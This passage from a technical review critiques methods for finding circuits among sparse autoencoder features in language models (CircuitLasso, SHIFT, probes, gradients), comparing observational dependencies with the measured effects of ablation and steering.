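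Benchmark networks are too small to test SAE features properly, so Yin and colleagues did a qualitative case study on GPT-2 small, using the CoLA sentences. They started from four features in the last layer, which they labeled "-self", hunger or thirst, tiredness, and final punctuation, and followed the links back to layer 8.

They describe several patterns along these paths. Some concepts persist from layer to layer. In other cases, a feature combines concepts from two earlier features or narrows one down. For example, a layer-10 feature for words ending in "-self" leads to a layer-11 feature for "himself" alone. A hunger feature in layer 9 also leads to an eating feature in layer 10. They take this as a sign that the circuit can capture cause and effect.

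The paths are easy to read partly because Yin and colleagues say they picked the starting features and their inputs for human-interpretable illustration, without a fixed cutoff. Only one of the four starting features, "-self", is among the five with the largest weights for predicting grammaticality. The example therefore shows that the regression's output contains some readable paths, but not that its strongest links are usually readable.

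The researchers also judge links by what the features mean. They accept the link from hunger to eating because hunger leads people to eat, and they call the link from hunger to "-self" spurious because the concepts are unrelated. The two can still appear together, as in the CoLA sentence "He said that himself was hungry." The researchers don't report changing the earlier feature in either link to check whether the later one responds. Judging by meaning alone, they could reject a link the network uses or accept one that is only a by-product of the sentences in the dataset.

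They do intervene on features when they test the circuit as a whole. Following Marks and colleagues, they define the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the average score when everything outside the circuit is replaced by its average activation, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score when everything is. Here $m$ is the predicted probability that a sentence is grammatical minus the probability that it isn't. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Completeness applies the same formula to the parts outside the circuit, and its ideal value is 0.

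By these measures, the regression circuit did about as well as a circuit found with SHIFT, the gradient-based procedure of Marks and colleagues. To make the comparison even, Yin and colleagues removed SHIFT's error terms, which represent what the SAEs fail to capture, along with its attention and MLP features. Marks and colleagues had found that removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so both circuits may have been tested in a model that was already impaired.

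Similar faithfulness is also weak evidence of similar quality. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on four language-model tasks, using a related score and average activations as replacements. In 27.6% of pairs, the circuit with the better score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

Ablating features tests whether the regression found the right features, but not whether it found the right links between them. Two circuits with the same features and completely different links would get the same score.

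Yin and colleagues do ablate links too, but only inside the regression. They set a fitted weight to zero and recompute the regression's own prediction,

$$\hat m = \hat A_{L,y}^\top z_L ,$$

from the last-layer features $z_L$. GPT-2 small plays no part in this step beyond supplying the recorded activations. A link with a large weight will therefore seem important whether or not the network uses it. In the three-component example from the last section, omitting $b$ from the recording gave $a$ a false weight of 2. Deleting that weight would greatly change the regression's prediction of $c$, while changing $a$ in the network would leave $c$ exactly as it was.

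A few links account for most of the regression's prediction. This describes how the fitted weights are distributed, and the sparsity penalty encourages this concentration. Testing whether GPT-2 small uses these links would require cutting the corresponding connections.

### Predicting professions without using gender

The biography experiment has a clearer measure of success. The task is to tell professors from nurses. In the training data every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can succeed by detecting gender. The test data contain equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

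As in the timing comparison, Yin and colleagues fitted a sparse classifier to the SAE features of a single layer, such as layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. They then switched off the gender-related features, with or without retraining afterwards. The table shows the percentage of professions predicted correctly, with the figure for the worst-performing group in brackets. The groups are male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

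| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 (24.4) | 69.6 (4.1) | 70.8 (23.4) |
| SHIFT | 88.5 (76.0) | 72.8 (43.7) | 77.1 (67.9) |
| Regression | 90.5 (75.8) | 77.5 (50.5) | 81.5 (69.8) |
| Sparse probing | 84.0 (70.0) | 90.5 (87.5) | 95.0 (91.0) |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 (89.0) | 94.2 (92.4) | 96.0 (90.3) |
| Regression, retrained | 94.2 (88.7) | 95.1 (92.9) | 96.9 (91.5) |
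| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 (91.4) | 95.1 (91.7) | 95.7 (90.5) |

The retrained regression was about one percentage point more accurate than retrained SHIFT on each model and ran faster. It did at least as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. After retraining, gender could be predicted from the edited classifier with only 50.5% to 52.8% accuracy, where 50% is chance.

A one-point advantage is too small to rank the two methods. Yin and colleagues give no error bars, and their SHIFT figures for Pythia-70M are identical to those in the original paper by Marks and colleagues, so they may not come from a new run. The classifiers also differ in their inputs, because SHIFT converts the edited features back into model activations before classifying them, whereas the regression classifies the feature values directly. Yin and colleagues attribute their small advantage to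 this direct editing, not to better circuits.

Without retraining, sparse probing of the same SAE features was 13 points more accurate than the regression on both Gemma models. The choice and training of the classifier therefore seem to matter at least as much as the method used to find the features.

This experiment provides little evidence about links between layers because the classifier doesn't contain any. The accuracies would be the same whether the regressions between layers had recovered every link or none. Yin and colleagues say that it isn't a multilayer circuit experiment. The experiment does show that sparse regression is a quick way to find features that a person can use to edit a classifier.

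### An unsuccessful search for readable links

David reports a discouraging result in a LessWrong post on a separate attempt to explain GPT-2 small with links between SAE features. His team, working on a project for the AI safety research mentoring programme SPAR, used the gradient method of Marks and colleagues instead of regression, and applied it to one prompt at a time.

The five reported prompts include "Copyright (C" and "To be or not to be, that is the". The feature with the largest estimated effect on the next token matched the model's top prediction on only two of the five prompts. One of these features was for closing parentheses and the other was for "question". For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted various surnames that go with Michael, although the model gave "Jordan" a probability of 81%.

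The links were even less informative. The three strongest inputs to the parenthesis feature were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. The "question" feature had mostly the same inputs, including the exclamation feature and one of the unclear ones, although the prompts have little in common.

David concludes that features from separate layers can't be combined into full explanations, and that researchers probably need features that span several layers, like those in Anthropic's later work. Five prompts, one small model and one method are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. His team also judged the links by whether they helped a person understand the prediction. A real link can fail that test, so the result doesn't show that the gradient method found the wrong links.

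It doesn't test regression either, but regression would share some of the same problems. CircuitLasso also links features from separate SAEs, so it has the same difficulty if the cause is using a separate set of features for each layer. If the cause is instead the gradients or explaining one prompt at a time, regression on thousands of sentences might avoid the difficulty.

The contrast with the readable paths in the grammaticality study may come mostly from how each team chose its examples. David's team reported the strongest features and links for each prompt, whatever they meant, while Yin and colleagues looked for paths that made sense. One could test this by listing the regression's strongest links for features chosen in advance and counting how many a person can interpret.

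## Whether an observed dependency predicts the effect of an intervention

People who find a link between two features often want to use it, for example by switching off the first feature to suppress a behaviour. A link found in recorded activations helps only if changing the first feature changes what comes after it. Guo and colleagues tested a simple case, whether a regression weight predicts the effect of editing one SAE feature, and found that the weights predicted it poorly. Their mathematics applies to observational methods in general, but they mostly tested a much weaker regression than CircuitLasso.

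### Defining the effect

Let $H$ be the activations at one layer, at every token position after the first. Let $F(H)$ be the log-probability of the right answer, as the rest of the network computes it from $H$. An edit $\Delta(H)$ is whatever the researcher adds to the activations. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, usually a multiple of a feature's direction. Ablation subtracts the feature's own contribution, so the edit is large where the feature is strongly active and zero where it is silent. Guo and colleagues want to predict the first-order effect of the edit, averaged over prompts:

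$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

This is the attribution patching estimate, except that the edit replaces the difference between corrupted and clean activations. Suppose ablating a feature subtracts 2 on one prompt, where the slope is 0.1, and nothing on another. The two effects are −0.2 and 0, so $\alpha$ is −0.1.

Guo and colleagues compare it with the prediction of a linear probe. They regress the log-probability on the projection of the last token's activation onto the feature's direction, then multiply the fitted weight by the average size of the edit to get the prediction. They fit the probe within groups of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length. Without this grouping, most of a typical weight would reflect differences between answers and lengths.

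### Recordings that fit many different effects

Recordings alone can leave the effect of an edit completely undetermined. To prove this, Guo and colleagues start with the network's real function $F$ and one observed activation $x_0$. They choose a direction $\zeta$ perpendicular to every difference between observed activations, and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_0).$$

The added term is zero on every observed activation, so $F$ and $F_\zeta$ would produce identical recordings and therefore the same correlations, probe weights and importance scores. But the slopes of the two functions differ by $\zeta$ everywhere. If the edit averages $\bar u$ over the prompts, its effect differs by $\bar u^\top \zeta$ between the two functions. Rescaling or reversing $\zeta$ can therefore produce an effect of any size and either sign. The edit's full effect shifts by the same amount as its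 first-order part.

For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, and two prompts produce the activations $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ with outputs 1 and 3. The functions $x_1$, $x_1 + 10x_2$ and $x_1 - 10x_2$ all fit both observations. Adding 1 to the second coordinate changes the output by 0, 10 or −10, depending on which function the network computes.

The result requires that the average edit lie at least partly outside the space spanned by the differences between observed activations, and that the functions considered possible include $F$ plus any linear function. Knowing the weights removes the ambiguity, because one can then compute the gradient directly. A network can have slopes that never show up in ordinary runs. In the toy network of Grant and colleagues, for example, an intervention activated a hidden unit that no natural input activated, though such slopes may be unlikely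 in real networks.

The first condition held easily in Guo and colleagues' tests. No group had more than 11 prompts, so the observed differences spanned at most 10 dimensions, while each model's activations have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions at every position. Typically, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the observed space. These tests provide little evidence about larger datasets, because the construction fails if the recorded activations vary in every direction.

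Even a large dataset may not cover every possible edit to SAE features. Yin and colleagues used 8,551 CoLA sentences, which can span at most 8,550 of the 32,768 dimensions in a layer's feature space. So for at least 24,218 features, an edit to that feature alone lies partly outside the observed space.

CircuitLasso could still recover the right links if the Lasso's conditions hold, because adding $\zeta$ would usually create many small dependencies and so break the sparsity assumption. The proposition therefore shows only that we can't identify the right links from the recordings without assuming sparsity.

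### Three sources of error in a probe

The second result of Guo and colleagues is an exact formula for the gap between the probe's prediction, $\rho$, and the first-order effect, $\alpha$. Let $\gamma$ be the average gradient over the prompts. Let $v$ be the change in the whole activation that usually accompanies the change the edit makes to the probe's input. Then

$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{(\rho - v^\top\gamma)}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u)^\top \gamma}_{\text{omitted variables}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta(H) - \bar u)^\top(\nabla F(H) - \gamma)\big]}_{\text{edit and sensitivity vary together}} .$$

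The curvature term, called the Stein residual, is the difference between the slope of a line fitted across prompts and the average of the slopes at individual prompts. The omitted-variable term arises because other parts of the activation normally change with the feature, whereas the edit changes only the feature. The last term is zero for steering, where the edit is the same on every prompt. It matters for ablation if the model is more sensitive to a feature on prompts where the feature is more active.

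Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column of the table shows the average change in output from making the full edit.

| Source of error | Observed activations | Output | Edit | Probe | First-order effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variables | $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
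| Edit and sensitivity vary together | 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The $(X, X)$ row is the earlier case where two coordinates are always equal and the network reads only the second. A regression on both coordinates can't determine their separate weights. But if the second coordinate varies a little by itself, the same regression recovers the correct weights, 0 and 1, while the probe on the first coordinate still predicts 1.

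In the ablation example, the probe predicts the effect of the full edit exactly, at −0.5, while the gradient predicts twice the actual effect. The probe is right because the network produces both 0 and 2 without intervention, and the fitted line passes through both points. Likewise, in the curvature example, patching an activation of −1 into a run where it was 1 lowers the output by 2, as the probe predicts, while the gradient predicts a fall of 6. A line fitted across natural values can therefore predict the effect of a patch between them better than a local slope can. But an omitted variable makes the probe's prediction wrong whatever the size of the edit.

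### Tests on real features

Guo and colleagues then measured the gap in four models, using one SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks included country capitals, antonyms, indirect object identification and two-digit subtraction. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. For most features, they based the selection on FDFI, the observational importance score behind the "Turkish" example in the first section.

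The next table gives the median size of the first-order effect of steering, as a percentage of the probe's weight. This would be 100% if the probe were right. The last two columns show how often each method predicted the correct sign when ablating a single feature changed the output.

| Model | Feature–task pairs | Effect as % of probe weight | Correct sign, gradient (%) | Correct sign, probe (%) |
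|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6 | 92 | 21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2 | 91 | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8 | 93 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2 | 97 | 35 |

The curvature and omitted-variable terms were each typically between 40% and 92% as large as the weight itself, so neither explains the gap alone.

Noise inflates weights fitted to small groups, but it doesn't explain the whole gap. If the true weights had equalled the first-order effects, noise alone would have produced median percentages between 6.7 and 22.6, depending on the model. Keeping only groups of six or more prompts also left the percentages low, between 2.7 and 5.6. The evidence is weaker for individual pairs, because the gap was statistically distinguishable from zero in only 227 of 756.

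The probe gets the sign of the effect right less than half the time, mostly because it reads only the last token. When a feature is active only on earlier tokens, the probe predicts no change, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong. This happened in 213 of the 548 pairs in which ablation had a non-negligible first-order effect. In the 331 pairs where the probe did predict a noticeable change, the predicted sign matched the gradient's about 66% of the time, so the probe is a poor guide to signs even in those pairs.

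The gradient predicted the effects of small edits best, as expected. When Guo and colleagues steered features by a quarter of their usual variation, the measured effect per unit almost exactly matched the gradient in all 380 pairs they tried. These edits typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%, so the match mainly confirms that they computed the derivative correctly.

The gradient was less accurate for larger steps. When a feature was moved by as much as its highest observed activation, the gradient was off by more than half of its own value for 4% to 24% of the pairs selected with FDFI. At five times that distance, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. The gradient was still closer to the actual effect than the probe's weight was in at least 95% of pairs, but at the larger distance both were poor predictions.

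### Choosing features to edit

Editing a model often requires only a good ranking of features, not the exact size of each effect. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues identified the feature with the largest response when steered by its maximum activation. Choosing at random would have found this feature in about 3 combinations. FDFI found it in 3, the probe's weight in 1, and the gradient in 16.

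They also chose sets of up to ten features and ablated them on new prompts. In all 28 combinations, the sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation or by the probe's weight. On Gemma-2-9B, the gradient sets changed the log-probability by 2.17 standard deviations on average and the probe's sets changed it by 0.03, probably because many features with large weights were rarely active. However, the comparison favoured the gradient, because they chose each gradient set to have the largest combined effect in one direction. For the other methods, they ranked features without regard to sign, so the features' effects could cancel.

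FDFI, the observational method that considers many features together, came closest to the gradient in this test. The gradient sets had larger effects in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the average difference was 0.49 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.44. On Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had larger effects on average. FDFI is the method most like CircuitLasso because it starts from a joint regression on several hundred features averaged over tokens. Unlike CircuitLasso, it uses a penalty that doesn't set weights to zero, and it turns the fit into scores that share credit among correlated features.

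In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found another case in which better use of recordings helped predict the effect of an intervention. They told Gemma-2-9B to give wrong answers about factual statements and used an existing probe that reads truthfulness from the activations. They ranked SAE features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Ablating 16 features that ranked highly in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only in the first and 1% for random ones.

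They then chose 16 features by combining the match with how active each feature was. Ablating these features flipped 17.6% of the answers, even though the selection used no gradients of the model's output. This is one probe on one task, but it suggests that ranking by weights alone discards useful information in the recordings.

Researchers also choose features by the words that activate them, which can be misleading. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave two scores to each feature in a sample from two Gemma 2 models. Both use the 20 words that the feature's direction promotes most strongly through the model's final output matrix. The input score is high if those words activate the feature. The output score is high if amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce those words.

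Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school" at higher strength. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write fluent sentences about hair.

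Discarding features with low output scores raised the average number of target words per generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4, while discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. Some of this gain is expected, because the output score and the success measure count the same words. On AxBench, a separate steering benchmark that also rates fluency and instruction following, the filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another. These averages cover only the features that passed the filter, so some of the improvement may come from dropping concepts that are hard to steer. Arad and colleagues computed the output score by intervening, with one forward pass per feature, so their results support using a quick intervention to check features already found by observation.

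Removing a feature may have little effect even when its meaning is obvious. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. They ablated features whose direction closely matched the word's embedding, so they didn't test selection by activation. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one SAE, ablating these features lowered the word's logit significantly more than ablating control features of similar strength. But many effects were small. Only 13% of features for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of features for digits.

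The result also varied with the SAE. Cho and colleagues measured the word's rank at the layer where they had ablated the feature, and counted a recovery if the rank stayed within twice its earlier value. They found recovery for 96–98% of features from the LlamaScope SAEs and 62–71% of those from the GemmaScope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models. LlamaScope and GemmaScope are for different language models, so the models may account for part of the difference. If several features in an SAE represent the same word, a regression can correctly detect that a later component depends on the word and still link that component to a feature whose removal changes little.

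### How much of this applies to joint regression

CircuitLasso uses all the features of the previous layer together, whereas the probe uses one feature at one position. This should reduce the omitted-variable error, as it does in the $(X, X)$ example once the two coordinates differ slightly. It can't remove the error entirely, because the regression still leaves out whatever the SAE fails to capture. Guo and colleagues' figure of 2.8% to 4.6% therefore can't be used to estimate CircuitLasso's error.

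Averaging features over tokens, as CircuitLasso does, also largely fixes the probe's failure to account for earlier words. Guo and colleagues tried this with single-feature probes. The probe that read only the last token predicted no change for 9% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model, and with averaged features this fell to zero. But the first-order effects were still typically only 6% to 17% of what the averaged probes predicted, and the sign was wrong in 16% to 52% of cases, so reading only the last token was not the only problem. Giving the probe the same feature at several positions changed the sign of the weight at the last token in 108 of 361 pairs, while the effect of the edit stayed the same. Joint regression could plausibly give very different weights from single-feature probes, but these experiments don't show whether those weights would be closer to the effects.

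Yin and colleagues also have a different target, because they want only the dependency skeleton, which shows which links exist but not how strong they are. A weight thirty times too large still points to a real link if the feature has any influence at all. The covariance between edit and sensitivity affects only the size of the prediction, so it doesn't count against a skeleton. Guo and colleagues also measured effects on the final answer, which pass through every later layer. A link between adjacent layers involves less computation and probably less curvature.

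Three criticisms apply despite these differences. When there are more features than sentences, the answer depends on the sparsity assumption. Curvature can hide a real link or create a false one. And researchers must rank the links to get a circuit of manageable size, so the sizes of the weights matter even if nobody interprets them as effects.

Ranking features by weight alone is risky because a feature with small average activations needs a large weight to affect the prediction much. Suppose one feature has a weight of 12 and an average activation of 0.01, and another has a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 1. The first contributes 0.12 to the prediction on average and the second contributes 0.5, but the first ranks higher. Yin and colleagues' ranking across the whole dataset has this problem because it uses weights on the original scale. Their ranking for single sentences avoids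 it by including activations.
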